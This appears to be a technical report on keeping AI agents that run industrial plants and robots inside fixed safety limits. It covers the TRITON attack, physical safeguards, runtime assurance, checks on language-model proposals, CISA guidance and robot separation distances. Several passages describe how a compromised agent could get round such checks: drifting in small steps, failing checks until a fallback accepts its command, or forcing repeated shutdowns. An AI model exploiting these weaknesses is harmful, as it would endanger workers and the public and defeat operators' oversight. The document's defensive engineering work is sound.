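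According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), bugs in the malware caused an anomaly that the controllers detected, and the plant automatically went into a safe state. Idaho National Laboratory adds that the program code in the redundant processors had failed a validation check. Because the controllers stop when they detect a fault in themselves, they protected the plant and exposed the intruders, but the fault occurred because the malware had bugs. Checking that a controller's copies of a program match does not establish that the program is safe.

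The US government attributes the malware to TsNIIKhM, a Russian state research institute. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment of one of the institute's employees, unsealed in March 2022. The indictment, which no court has tested, alleges that the conspirators wanted to stop the safety systems from working while the plant appeared to run normally, and that in 2018 they tried and failed to break into the computers of a US company with similar refineries.

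Nobody was hurt, and the plant suffered no physical damage. ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), a US government analysis, explains that a safety system does not control the process directly, so a damaged one cannot make a working process malfunction. Physical harm would require the process and its safety system to fail at the same time. Dragos also notes that a safety system with compromised security can still be safe if it shuts the plant down when it fails.

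A compromised AI agent in charge of the process could already meet half of that condition, because the permissions it needs for its job also let it make the process misbehave. It could then cause an accident without any skill at writing malware if the safety system had already failed, or if the operator had given it access to the safety system as well.

### Keeping the safety system out of reach

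A safety instrumented system is supposed to be separate from the rest of the plant's network, but Dragos found that many companies connect the two. A shared network needs less wiring and lets operators view the safety sensors on their ordinary screens. It may also let anyone who gets into the control network reach the safety controllers.

Dragos describes a middle option in which a firewall lets other computers read the safety system's data but not change its outputs or program. The FBI recommends a unidirectional gateway, a device that lets data out of the safety network but lets nothing in. Either would let an AI agent use the safety readings when it plans its work. The gateway is stronger, because a mistake in the firewall's rules could allow those changes. A completely separate network is safer still, but the plant then can't use the safety readings for ordinary control.

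The computer engineers use to write the safety program needs the same separation. Dragos reports that engineers at many sites reach the control network by remote desktop from their office computers, so a stolen password may be enough to get to the engineering stations. The FBI advises companies to connect safety engineering stations only to the safety network and to keep the controllers in locked cabinets. An engineer then has to walk to the station to change the safety program. Dragos considers this a modest burden because safety programs change much less often than ordinary control programs.

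The Triconex controllers also had a physical key switch. A controller accepts changes to its program when the switch is in the "program" position but is not supposed to when it is in the "run" position. Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* reports that the intruders found some controllers that needed a turn of the key and installed the malware on others that the plant had left in the program position.

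A key switch is a useful barrier to an AI agent because software cannot turn it. But it works only if people turn it back from the program position after making changes, and in a plant that changes often, engineers may have reason to leave it there. ICS-CERT lists the switch among several measures that reduce the risk, none of which is a complete solution. The FBI recommends regular audits of the keys and an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a switch is in the program position. If an AI agent sorts the plant's alarms, it would be sensible to send this one directly to a person.

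A mechanical fault was a plausible explanation for the first trip in June, and a plant that must restart quickly has a strong incentive to accept such an explanation. Idaho National Laboratory identified 41 traces that the intruders' methods could have left before the August trip, and judged that staff had a good chance of noticing 14 of them in the preceding 90 days. A plant that uses an AI agent could require a review of the agent's recent commands after every trip, even one that seems to have an ordinary cause, because the trip may be the only visible sign that something is wrong with the agent.

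### Springs, relays and overflow pipes

After an attack on the safety controllers, engineers can no longer rely on the old failure probabilities. Wright and colleagues argue that those probabilities apply only to safeguards that an attacker cannot reach digitally. Any other safeguard should get "no or low credit" in the calculation, because its reliability record comes from years when nobody was trying to disable it.

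The table applies this rule to the tank, with the figures used above. "No credit" means that the layer's failure probability becomes 1.

| What a compromised agent can reach | Calculation | Expected overflows |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the alarm nor the SIS | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | One in 10,000 years |
| The alarm | 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 | One in 1,000 years |
| The alarm and the SIS | 0.1 × 1 × 1 | One in 10 years |

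These figures are still too favourable, because they assume a demand rate of one every ten years and the agent can raise it. In the last row, only the agent's behaviour prevents an overflow.

An overflow pipe at 1.05 m, wide enough to carry half a litre per second, would change that, because water would leave as fast as it enters and the level could not reach the rim. The pipe could still become blocked, but not by a command.

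*Spring-Based Cybersecurity*, an article by the safety consultancy Kenexis, describes the industrial equivalents. A spring holds a relief valve shut against the pressure in a vessel. When the pressure exceeds the spring's force, the valve opens and the contents escape to a place that can hold them safely. US law requires relief valves on nearly all pressure vessels. A mechanical overspeed trip protects a turbine in a similar way. A spring holds a small weight to the spinning shaft, and if the shaft turns too fast, the weight moves outwards, strikes a lever and shuts off the steam.

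The force on the weight increases with the square of the speed, so the device responds strongly to a moderate excess. When Stuxnet sped up the centrifuges at Natanz by about a third, the force on any such weight would have risen by 80%. Kenexis argues that overspeed and overpressure devices could have prevented most of the damage. This is plausible for the pressure attack, since a spring-loaded valve would not have depended on the PLCs that Stuxnet took over. It is less certain for the speed attack, because an overspeed trip would not respond when the attack slowed the rotors down, and it might be difficult to fit one to such a thin rotor.

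In the broader approach, which Idaho National Laboratory calls cyber-informed engineering, engineers design the process so that even a successful attack cannot cause unacceptable physical damage. Lampe and Gold (2025), in *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation*, sort the physical measures into the groups in the table. The tank examples are illustrative.

| Measure | How it works | Example for the tank |
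|---|---|---|
| Direct replacement | A physical mechanism does the job instead of software | A float valve closes the inlet at 0.8 m |
| Redundancy | A physical mechanism and the software work together | The pump starts only if the PLC commands it and a timer relay shows that ten minutes have passed since the last start |
| Boundary | A physical threshold backs up a limit in the software | An overflow pipe at 1.05 m |

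The timer relay would protect the pump from the rapid switching in case D, which no ordinary trip would catch. It enforces the earlier limit of six starts an hour, which an agent could not change even if it controlled the PLC. Like the earlier rule, the relay could block a start that the plant needs during a surge, but a wide enough overflow pipe could carry the surplus away. Physical limits therefore work best when engineers design them together.

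Kenexis suggests a way to decide where such measures are necessary. For each hazard in an existing safety study, the team asks whether a command from the control system could cause it, and whether a command could also defeat every safeguard against it. If both are true and the consequences are serious, the team adds a safeguard that no command can reach. The method applies to AI agents almost unchanged, and it does not require an estimate of how likely an agent is to be compromised.

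The extra safeguard can be electrical. Kenexis gives the example of a reactor in which a safety controller opens a valve to release pressure if the temperature gets too high. Many temperature sensors report their reading as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps. If those currents represent 0 to 400 °C, 300 °C corresponds to 16 milliamps. The plant can send the same current to a simple relay that opens the valve at 16 milliamps, whatever the safety controller does. Kenexis calls this second path hack-proof, but that holds only if no software can change how the sensor converts temperature into current.

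Simpler equipment also has drawbacks. Lampe and Gold discuss variable-speed drives, which save energy by running a motor only as fast as necessary. Engineers configure many newer drives through software, so someone who gains access to that software could change how the motor runs. A company could instead buy a drive with physical switches for its settings, or use a plain motor starter and pay more for electricity. Lampe and Gold also acknowledge that physical controls are hard to apply on a large scale, because engineers often have to design them for a particular situation.

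Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* presents cyber-informed engineering as an addition to cybersecurity standards, not a replacement. The standards may also have to change. In a May 2026 talk at NIST, *Improving Cybersecurity Risk Management for Industrial Control Systems through Cyber-Informed Engineering*, Lampe (2026) treated information security as purely preventive, identified a gap in NIST's families of security controls, and proposed defining engineering controls to address it.

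### Harm without a trip, and harm from trips

Neither a spring nor a safety controller responds until the process reaches its limit, and much harm can happen before then. One reason is that Part 3 of IEC 61511, in the edition IEC published as *EN 61511-3:2017* (2017), applies to safety functions that protect workers, the public or the environment. Companies may use the same methods to protect equipment, but the standard does not require it. A safety system can therefore meet the standard in full without preventing worn pumps, spoiled batches or wasted energy.

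Some of this damage accumulates at values that are acceptable for a short time. Suppose a reactor normally runs at 170 °C and trips at 200 °C. An agent that holds it at 190 °C never causes a trip. By a common rule of thumb, chemical reactions double in speed with every 10 °C increase, so if the catalyst's decay follows this rule, it will wear out four times as fast. Lowering the trip to 185 °C would prevent this, but would also stop the plant during harmless fluctuations. A limit on the total time above 180 °C would match the damage more closely, and engineers could put it in the agent's command rules or in a separate monitor.

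Lampe and Gold say that engineers must protect reliability and performance as well as safety. The distinction matters for AI agents because their most likely errors may well harm performance rather than safety. An agent that misunderstands its goal might waste chemicals for months without bringing the process near a dangerous state.

The trip itself can also do harm. Dragos considered a plant shutdown the most likely result of an attack on a safety system, because causing one takes far less knowledge of the process than causing physical damage. Staff who cannot explain a trip have to investigate before they restart the plant, so the shutdown can last much longer than the fault. Petro Rabigh lost 17 days to two trips, although the intruders apparently intended neither.

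An AI agent can cause a trip without access to the safety instrumented system (SIS) by pushing the process to a limit at which the SIS is designed to shut it down. If each trip stopped a plant for seven days, as the first one did at Petro Rabigh, one trip a month would keep it idle for 84 days a year. More reliable safety equipment would not help, because the equipment is already working as designed. The plant has to keep the process from reaching those limits by restricting the agent's commands.

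Stopping is usually the safe state for a chemical plant. It is less clearly safe for a water works or a power station, whose customers may include hospitals. An agent that repeatedly causes shutdowns could also weaken a safety system without ever sending it a message. After the fifth shutdown in a month, a manager may be tempted to raise the trip limit or switch the safety function off until somebody finds the cause.

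### Standards for AI in functional safety

Functional safety is the part of engineering that deals with equipment that must work correctly to keep people safe. The main international document on AI in this field is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It covers using AI inside a safety function, using conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls, and using AI to design safety functions.

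An AI agent supervised by an ordinary SIS belongs to the second category, which existing methods fit best. The safety function contains no AI, so engineers can test it, calculate its failure probability and assign it a SIL as before. They need to revise the demand rate and check that the agent has no path to the safety system.

AI inside the safety function is harder to reconcile with the SIL calculation. A valve's failure rate comes from records of many similar valves, which wear out at roughly random times. A trained model tends to fail on particular inputs and may fail each time they recur, so voting among three copies of it would add little protection. A low error rate in past tests is also weak evidence if another AI agent runs the process, because that agent influences which inputs the model receives. CISA already advises plants to keep language models out of safety decisions.

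TR 5469 is a technical report, so it informs engineers but does not set requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can set requirements. ISO/IEC registered two parts of TS 22440 as new projects in May 2024, one on requirements and one giving guidance. A third part contains examples of application, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

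Plants may use AI to design safety functions before they use it inside those functions, since companies already sell agents that write control programs. A safety program rarely changes and takes no action until the plant needs it, so a mistake that the tests missed could stay hidden for years. If the same agent also runs the plant and has a wrong model of the process, it could bring the process to a dangerous state that the safety program it wrote does not recognise as dangerous.

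## AI controllers held inside fixed limits, from data-centre cooling to language models

A safety instrumented system acts only when the process reaches a limit. Companies that let AI operate equipment directly have added limits around the AI itself, to block bad decisions before they reach the equipment or let a simpler controller correct their effects in time. Early deployments used models trained for a single job, and language models came later.

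### Cooling Google's data centres

In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended ways to cool Google's data centres with less energy. Operators carried out the recommendations by hand, which took so much effort that they asked whether the system could act by itself. By August 2018 it was doing so in several data centres, as Gamble and Gao describe in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018).

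Every five minutes, the system sends readings from thousands of sensors to neural networks in the cloud, which predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system discards actions in which it has low confidence and actions that would break the operators' safety constraints, then picks the remaining actions that should use the least energy. The data centre's own control system checks the instructions against a second set of constraints before carrying them out.

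Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. They do not discuss a compromised AI, so the right-hand column of the table is an inference.

| Safeguard | Would it restrain a compromised AI? |
|---|---|
| Estimate of confidence in each action | No, if the AI produces the estimate |
| Checks in the cloud and on site | The on-site check would, for any harm that its constraints cover; the cloud check might be compromised too |
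| Continuous monitoring for broken constraints | Yes, if it runs outside the AI |
| Automatic switch to a neutral state after a violation | Yes, on the same condition |
| Smooth transfer during the switch | No, but it avoids a sudden jolt to the equipment |
| Constant communication between cloud and site | No, because the connection carries bad commands as well as good ones |
| Conventional rules as a backup | Yes, once somebody or something has switched the AI off |
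| Human override | Yes, if a person notices the problem |

Google also kept the AI within a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety. Even so, its improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao attributed the growth to more training data and expected to widen the range as the technology matured.

One operator was impressed that the AI had learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. A detector trained on the site's old records might have raised an alarm, but a fixed limit on water temperature would have allowed the change as long as the water stayed within the equipment's range. Fixed limits therefore suit a controller meant to find new ways of running the plant.

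### A distillation column in Japan

An AI program ran part of a chemical plant for 35 consecutive days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, according to the Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa (2022). The plant, then owned by JSR, makes butadiene for synthetic rubber. A distillation column separates the butadiene from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature, and changes in the column's liquid level can spoil the product. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* explains that conventional control could not manage two of the valves, partly because weather changes disturbed the process, so operators had to set them by hand.

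The AI, FKDPP, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns which ones earn the highest score. Trial and error on a real column would be dangerous, so Yokogawa trained it on a simulator built from the plant's design data. Engineers then checked the trained model against past records, including how it responded to situations where the plant had run into problems. Next they gave it live readings, and experienced operators judged its instructions and typed them into the control system themselves. The AI moved the valves directly only after these stages were complete.

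The run relied mostly on the plant's own safeguards. The existing interlocks and safety instrumentation stayed in place, and the companies had planned what to do if the AI malfunctioned. One of the plant's staff recalls that several operators phoned during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was using the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators could have returned to normal operation at any time, but they had no easy way to tell whether an unfamiliar move was a mistake.

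The column's products met the required standards, and the trial continued for almost a year. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the AI used 40% less steam than manual control and coped with outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C. The plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the AI in March 2023. The staff say it keeps the liquid level within 5% of its target and they would like to reach 2%. All of these figures come from the supplier and its customer.

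Operators normally controlled these two valves by hand, so the fallback depends on operators who still know how to do it. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. A fallback that was reliable in 2022 may therefore become less reliable the longer the AI works well.

Yokogawa (2025) later announced that several coordinated FKDPP agents were controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The agents again trained on a simulator, took over in three phases, and worked within the plant's existing safety functions. Initial results showed reductions of 10% to 15% in steam and amine use (amine is the solvent that absorbs the gases) and about 5% in electricity use, though a detailed evaluation was still under way.

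Yokogawa made AI control a standard function of its main control system, CENTUM R7.02, on 19 November 2026, according to its announcement *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) reports that the AI runs as a block inside the field controller, which also runs the ordinary control loops, and that operators follow it on their usual screens. Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975, so many plants may soon be able to use AI control without a special project.

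The announcements do not discuss how this placement affects security. If the AI's commands never cross the network, a network firewall cannot stop them. The remaining barriers are limits in the controller's own program, the safety system and physical devices. But FKDPP works with process readings rather than text, so an attacker could not compromise it by hiding an instruction in a work order, as they might with a language model. They would have to replace the model or falsify its readings.

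### Runtime assurance

Interlocks and on-site checks block particular actions, but they do not necessarily prove that the plant will stay safe afterwards. Runtime assurance, also known as the Simplex design, aims to provide that proof. It pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple backup controller that engineers can. Before each action of the AI takes effect, a small program predicts where it would lead and applies this rule:

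u(k) = u_AI(k), if f(x(k), u_AI(k)) is in R

u(k) = u_backup(k), otherwise

Here *x*(k) is the present state of the process and *u*(k) is the command the equipment receives. The model *f* predicts the state at the next check. *R* is the recoverable set, which contains every state from which the backup can keep the process within its operating limits from then on.

Suppose the process starts in *R*. If the AI's action passes the check, the process will still be in *R* at the next one. If the action fails, the backup takes over from a state in *R*, and by definition it can keep the process within its limits from there. If the process can swing quickly, the program also has to check the states it passes through between checks. This reasoning doesn't depend on any assumption about the AI, so it covers a hostile agent as well as a mistaken one.

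For the water tank, suppose the agent operates the inlet valve and the pump directly and makes a decision every five minutes, like Google's system. The backup closes the inlet, which takes up to a minute. During that minute the level could rise another 0.5 mm × 60 = 30 mm, so the tank is recoverable up to 1.1 − 0.03 = 1.07 m. With the inlet open and the pump off, the level rises by 0.5 mm × 300 = 0.15 m between checks. The agent may therefore leave the tank filling only if the level is no higher than 1.07 − 0.15 = 0.92 m.

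The table follows an agent that starts at 0.65 m and commands the inlet to stay open and the pump to stay off.

| Time | Level | Predicted level at next check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 min | 0.65 m | 0.80 m | The command passes |
| 5 min | 0.80 m | 0.95 m | The command passes |
| 10 min | 0.95 m | 1.10 m | The backup closes the inlet |

The water rises no higher than 0.98 m. The command rule that looked ten minutes ahead would have blocked this routine filling at the start. Runtime assurance can allow it because the backup will still have time to act at the next check. More frequent checks would give the agent more freedom. With one check a second, the agent could keep filling until the level had almost reached 1.07 m.

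The guarantee depends on three conditions, and the tank shows how each can fail:

- **The model must be correct.** If the inlet delivers 20% more water than the model assumes, an agent that passes the check at 0.92 m will have filled the tank to the brim five minutes later, and it will spill while the valve closes. Engineers can allow for this by using the highest possible inflow in the calculation, which lowers the threshold from 0.92 m to about 0.88 m.
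- **The sensors must be truthful.** If the level sensor sticks at 0.8 m, the program predicts 0.95 m every time and lets the agent continue until the tank overflows. A separate float switch would still stop the water.
- **The safe set must cover the harm.** A set that limits only the water level would let the agent wear out the pump by switching it too often. An engineer could add the number of pump starts in the past hour to the state and limit it to six.

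This limit is a command rule, so it could block a pump start that the plant needs. The backup here works by closing the inlet, not by starting a pump, so it can act even when the agent has used all six starts.

The agent must also be unable to change the model, the recoverable set or the backup. Even then, a hostile agent could constantly propose unsafe actions so that the backup always ran the plant. The tank would not overflow, but customers might get less water.

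A gentler version, the safety filter, corrects the command instead of replacing it. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, give the general formula. In simplified form, the filter chooses the command *u* closest to the AI's command that satisfies

db/dt ≥ −α × b(x)

where *b* is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. For the tank, *b* can be 1.07 m minus the level. The condition then limits how fast the level may rise, and the limit tightens as the water gets higher. With α = 0.002 per second, the level may rise by 0.54 mm a second at 0.8 m, by 0.24 mm at 0.95 m, and not at all at 1.07 m. If the pump is off, the filter leaves the inlet fully open at 0.8 m and allows about half the flow at 0.95 m. This requires a valve that can open partway, since an on/off valve would simply have to close.

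### Checking what a language model proposes

Language models are harder to fit into a control system because they take seconds to respond and may answer the same question differently each time. Researchers have mostly dealt with this by putting ordinary programs between the model and the equipment, though their designs differ in what those programs check.

The simplest check compares each proposed step with a list of permitted ones. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, used a finite-state machine, which is a list of operating modes and the permitted moves between them. The language model proposes a route from a faulty mode to normal operation, and a program follows the route step by step. If a step is not on the list, the model receives an explanation and tries again.

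The researchers generated random machines with 4 to 25 modes and up to 300 permitted moves. The OpenAI models GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always found a valid route within five retries, and GPT-4o usually needed no retries. A much smaller Llama model succeeded on only 30% of the largest machines. A standard search algorithm would solve all of these puzzles, so the experiment is stronger evidence that a checker can correct a language model than that a plant needs a language model for this job.

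Vyas and Mercangöz also had language models control two small heaters while a fan cooled one of them. On the physical equipment, GPT-3.5 kept the average temperature within about 1.03 degrees of the target, compared with 0.76 for PID control. It took 34 seconds on average to respond, and sometimes more than a minute, while the temperatures kept changing. The language models made basic physics errors, such as giving both heaters the same power when one was already hotter. One model left out most of the heat loss and predicted a temperature 3.3 degrees too high after 30 seconds. These were old models even in 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

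The experiments differed from runtime assurance in how they handled repeated failures. The general design hands control to a fallback or a person if the model runs out of attempts, but in the route-planning test the program kept the last route after five retries, and in the heater test it applied the best action found so far. This does little harm when a model is trying to correct itself, but a compromised agent could deliberately fail every check until the program accepted its proposal.

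*Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026) separates proposing from acting more strictly. The language model can only observe the plant and make proposals, while ordinary programs verify and execute them. The verification program works from the plant's piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows how the equipment is connected. It checks that the equipment named in a proposal exists and can be operated, and that the action is consistent with the position the equipment takes when it fails. It also checks what the action would affect downstream and has a list of forbidden actions for each scenario.

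Schall wrote 43 proposals to test the program, which caught every fault of the kinds it was designed to cover. In 50 runs with a real language model, which proposed unsafe actions in 10% to 70% of runs depending on the scenario, again no fault of those kinds got through. All the scenarios were synthetic. Even if the 43 proposals had been a random sample of faulty ones, a checker that missed 6% of faults would have a 7% chance of catching all 43. A hostile agent would also look for harmful actions that break no rule, such as switching a permitted pump too often.

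Another approach limits how much any one agent can do. In Nogueira and Skogestad's *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory* (2026), each agent controls a single loop, and fixed priorities resolve conflicts between agents regardless of what the models output. Control engineers have long used selectors to resolve such conflicts. For example, if one agent requests that a tank's inlet valve be 80% open to supply enough water, and another requests 20% to prevent overflow, a selector that always takes the lower value opens the valve to 20%.

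Nogueira and Skogestad evaluated the design on the ventilation of a dairy barn over four days with weather from different seasons. The agents used a language model small enough to run offline on a consumer graphics card. They acted every five minutes and gave a written reason for each decision, which could go into the operators' logbook. The test covered ordinary operation, with no agent trying to do harm. In the tank example, a compromised supply agent could not override the guard by asking for more water. But if the guard itself were compromised and called for 100%, the selector would pass the other agent's 80%, and the tank would lose its overflow protection. Fixed priorities therefore help most when ordinary control logic, not another language model, guards the important limits.

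### Simulating each action first

Permissions and priorities barely account for an action's effects over the next half hour. Two designs from July 2026 simulate each proposed action before accepting it, as runtime assurance does.

*Neuro-Agentic Control* (Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) combined a language model with a general-purpose forecasting model and tested the system on recordings from the SWaT water treatment testbed. When the forecast shows a tank level above 1,000 mm, the language model suggests three ways to drain the tank. A program adds the expected effect of each to the forecast and picks the one with the lowest predicted peak. The language model sometimes suggested adding water to a tank that was about to overflow, and the program rejected those suggestions.

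The researchers reported that the system prevented 5 breaches in 15 trials, compared with 4 and 2 for versions that used two older types of forecasting model. The comparison is less favourable than it looks because each version was judged by its own forecast, and in many trials that forecast never reached 1,000 mm, so there was nothing to prevent. The new system prevented 5 of the 8 breaches it predicted, while one of the older versions prevented all 4 that it predicted. No water moved in any trial, and the program modelled draining as a straight line, without the plant's hydraulics.

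The attacks in this experiment altered the tank's data, not the agent itself. Some of them represented a faulty sensor. In those cases the level was not actually rising, and draining the tank would have been the wrong response. Gopali and colleagues left attacks on the forecasting model for later work.

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) describes a more thorough test on a simulated distillation column. Every five minutes, the open-weight language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposes new purity setpoints for the column's two products. A program called the gate copies the state of the simulated plant, runs the copy forward for 30 minutes with those setpoints, and checks the result against nine limits on purity, liquid levels, flows and equipment. If the result breaks any limit, the gate keeps the last setpoints it accepted and records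 which limit was broken and by how much.

Without the gate, the model sometimes abandoned the required purity. The gate reduced the worst accumulated error from 11.46 to 0.77 under one set of operating conditions and from 9.48 to 0.60 under another. Even with the gate, the model did not return to the correct target. Adding one line to the model's instructions stopped it from abandoning the target.

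In a larger series of 250 runs, the gate intervened 590 times. In 534 of those cases the required purity lay exactly on a safety limit, so even a sensible proposal could fail the check. Engineers would need to leave room between the target and the limit, or the gate would keep blocking normal work. The gate also corrected 318 harmful proposals.

Rosenthal found that the gate could not detect the start of a gradual slide, because it checked each proposal alone and each still looked acceptable. It intervened only towards the end. This part of the experiment comes closest to a subtly harmful command, although the agent was mistaken, not hostile. An agent that changed a tank's acid dosing in tiny steps could exploit the same weakness, unless the safe set limited the total change.

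The test also favoured the gate, because the gate made its predictions with a copy of the simulation that served as the plant. Its model was therefore as accurate as possible, whereas a real plant would behave somewhat differently from its simulation. The fallback is also weaker than the backup controller in runtime assurance, because setpoints that were safe five minutes ago may not be safe after a disturbance, and the design includes no proof that they are.

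None of these designs has yet been tested against an agent that knew the checks and tried to do harm within them. Schall's hand-written proposals came closest, but they tested the checker on faults it already covered. The results support using such checks against a language model's mistakes. For a compromised agent, the argument from runtime assurance is stronger because it does not depend on how the agent behaves, but it is only as good as the model of the physical system, the sensors and the safe set.

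### The language model as a slow supervisor

Du and Chan surveyed this research in September 2026 and argue that a language model should supervise control loops without becoming part of them. A fast inner loop may need to respond within milliseconds, which a language model cannot do. A language model also lacks the proof of stability that conventional controllers often have, which shows that the process will settle instead of swinging ever more widely. Du and Chan recommend that the model change setpoints, limits or tuning constants every few seconds or minutes, while a filter checks its output and a certified controller keeps the process stable.

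This arrangement also lets engineers reuse familiar mathematics. They can treat the model's response time as a network delay and a failed request as a lost message, after which the controller keeps its previous setpoint. An invented or wrong answer can be treated as a disturbance of limited size. If the inner loop can tolerate disturbances of that size, it should tolerate the model's errors too. Du and Chan present this as a template for a proof, and name the lack of stability proofs as the field's main open problem.

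Existing systems differ in how close the model gets to the equipment. A model that writes control code in advance allows the strongest guarantees, because engineers can verify the code before the plant runs it. A model that adjusts setpoints preserves the stability of the control loop below it. A model that drives the equipment directly offers only weak guarantees, based on experience.

Rosenthal's measurements partly support this division of labour. When the column had to reach a new target away from its normal operating conditions, the language model's accumulated error was, in the most favourable cases, at most about 36% of a standard predictive controller's. When it had to hold the column steady against disturbances, its error was about ten times larger. A second language model also did poorly at holding the column steady, but did not clearly show the same advantage in reaching new targets.

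The mathematics fits a mistaken model much better than a compromised one, because it assumes that large errors are rare. If a model sends a setpoint every five minutes and one in 1,000 is badly wrong, the plant receives a bad setpoint about every three and a half days, which an engineer can design for. A compromised agent could send a bad setpoint every five minutes. Stability would not help, because a good controller holds a harmful setpoint just as steadily as a useful one. The filter has to limit the worst setpoint the agent can send, however unlikely it would be from an uncompromised model.

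### The official guidance of December 2025

CISA and its partner agencies reached similar conclusions in their guidance on AI in operational technology. People remain responsible for safety, whatever tools they use. The guidance advises on reliability grounds that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, since they can invent plausible but false information. Operators who act on it could damage equipment or create unsafe conditions.

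The guidance also describes how to keep a person in the loop. If the AI only makes recommendations, the plant can put them through its existing process for approving changes. If the AI changes the control logic itself, the plant should add points where a person has to intervene, such as when a reading crosses a threshold or a separate sensor disagrees. Operators should also know when the AI tends to fail and how many false alarms to expect for each real one.

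The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI, which has no standing connection into the plant. The data can reach the business network through one-way transfers and monitored staging areas. An intruder who takes over the AI then has no ready-made path to the equipment. This arrangement works for predictive maintenance, where the AI needs only readings. An agent that sends commands needs some connection into the plant, so the plant would have to forbid that connection or control it closely, for example by having a person enter each approved setpoint.

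Plants should log the AI's actions under its own identity, keep an inventory of their AI components, and record the inputs and outputs of each component. The agencies also ask operators to define safe ranges for their equipment and watch for drift in the AI's behaviour.

Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies recommend setting thresholds in advance, such as a certain fall in the AI's performance, at which the plant stops using it. Emergency procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI, and staff need training to run the equipment without it. The agencies also advise buyers to insist on being able to switch off a product's AI features, and to ask whether those features can run without a permanent internet connection.

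The systems at Google and in Yokkaichi followed only part of this advice. Both kept a fallback and let people take over. But Google's AI sent instructions from the cloud over a constant connection, and the AI in Yokkaichi moved valves without a person approving each move. Requiring approval each time would have removed much of the benefit, since both companies introduced direct control to spare their operators that work. The guidance is voluntary, so each plant has to decide how much of the benefit to give up.

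## Safety limits on robots directed by AI

A compromised agent that controls a robot could injure people directly, by making the robot hit, crush or cut them. A robot's surroundings also change far more than those of a process plant. A water tank always overflows at the same level, but where a robot arm can safely swing depends on where people are standing.

Robots are in one respect easier to make safe than chemical processes, because they can usually stop. A stationary arm rarely injures anybody, while a chemical reaction may continue after its controls have stopped. A stationary arm can still be dangerous, for instance when it is holding something heavy above a workbench.

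### The rules for working near a robot

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2, according to The Robot Report, covers how companies build robots into applications and work cells. The consultancy IBF Solutions says the new edition divides robots into two classes. Class 1 robots are too weak to pose a significant hazard, so their safety functions usually need only performance level b, on a scale from a to e. (Performance levels serve much the same purpose for machinery as safety integrity levels do for process plants.) Class 2 contains nearly all other industrial robots and keeps the usual stricter requirements. According to ANSI, the US standards body, the new edition also adds cybersecurity to the extent that it affects the robot's safety.

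The new edition also incorporates the rules of ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that share a workspace with people. *Trends of Human-Robot Collaboration in Industry Contexts* defines that specification's four methods roughly as follows.

| Method | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Safety-rated monitored stop | Stops completely when a person enters its workspace |
| Hand guiding | Moves as a person guides it by hand |
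| Speed and separation monitoring | Slows down as a person comes closer |
| Power and force limiting | Works only within tolerable levels of force |

The manufacturer IDEC points out that ISO 10218 now refers to "collaborative applications" rather than "collaborative robots". The change is sensible because the same arm may be safe with a foam pad on the end and dangerous with a blade.

### Working out a safe distance

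Speed and separation monitoring depends on the protective separation distance. Podgorelec, Uran and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot*, define this as the minimum distance at which the robot can still stop before it hits a person. ISO/TS 15066 calculates it as a sum:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person moves before the robot has stopped. S_r is how far the robot moves before it begins to brake, and S_s is how far it moves while braking. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

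*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) explains that if no sensor measures the person's speed, the specification assumes 1.6 metres per second at distances above 0.5 m and 2.0 metres per second at shorter distances.

Suppose a robot arm is moving at 1 metre per second straight towards a person who is walking towards it. The sensors and controller take 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then takes 0.4 seconds to stop. If it slows evenly, its average speed while braking is half its original speed. At 0.5 metres per second, the same brakes stop it in 0.2 seconds. The allowances for reach and measurement errors total 0.2 metres.

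| Part of the distance | Robot at 1 m/s | Robot at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks | 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.80 m | 1.6 × 0.3 = 0.48 m |
| Robot moves before braking | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 m |
| Robot moves while braking | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 m | 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 m |
| Allowances | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Total | 1.30 m | 0.78 m |

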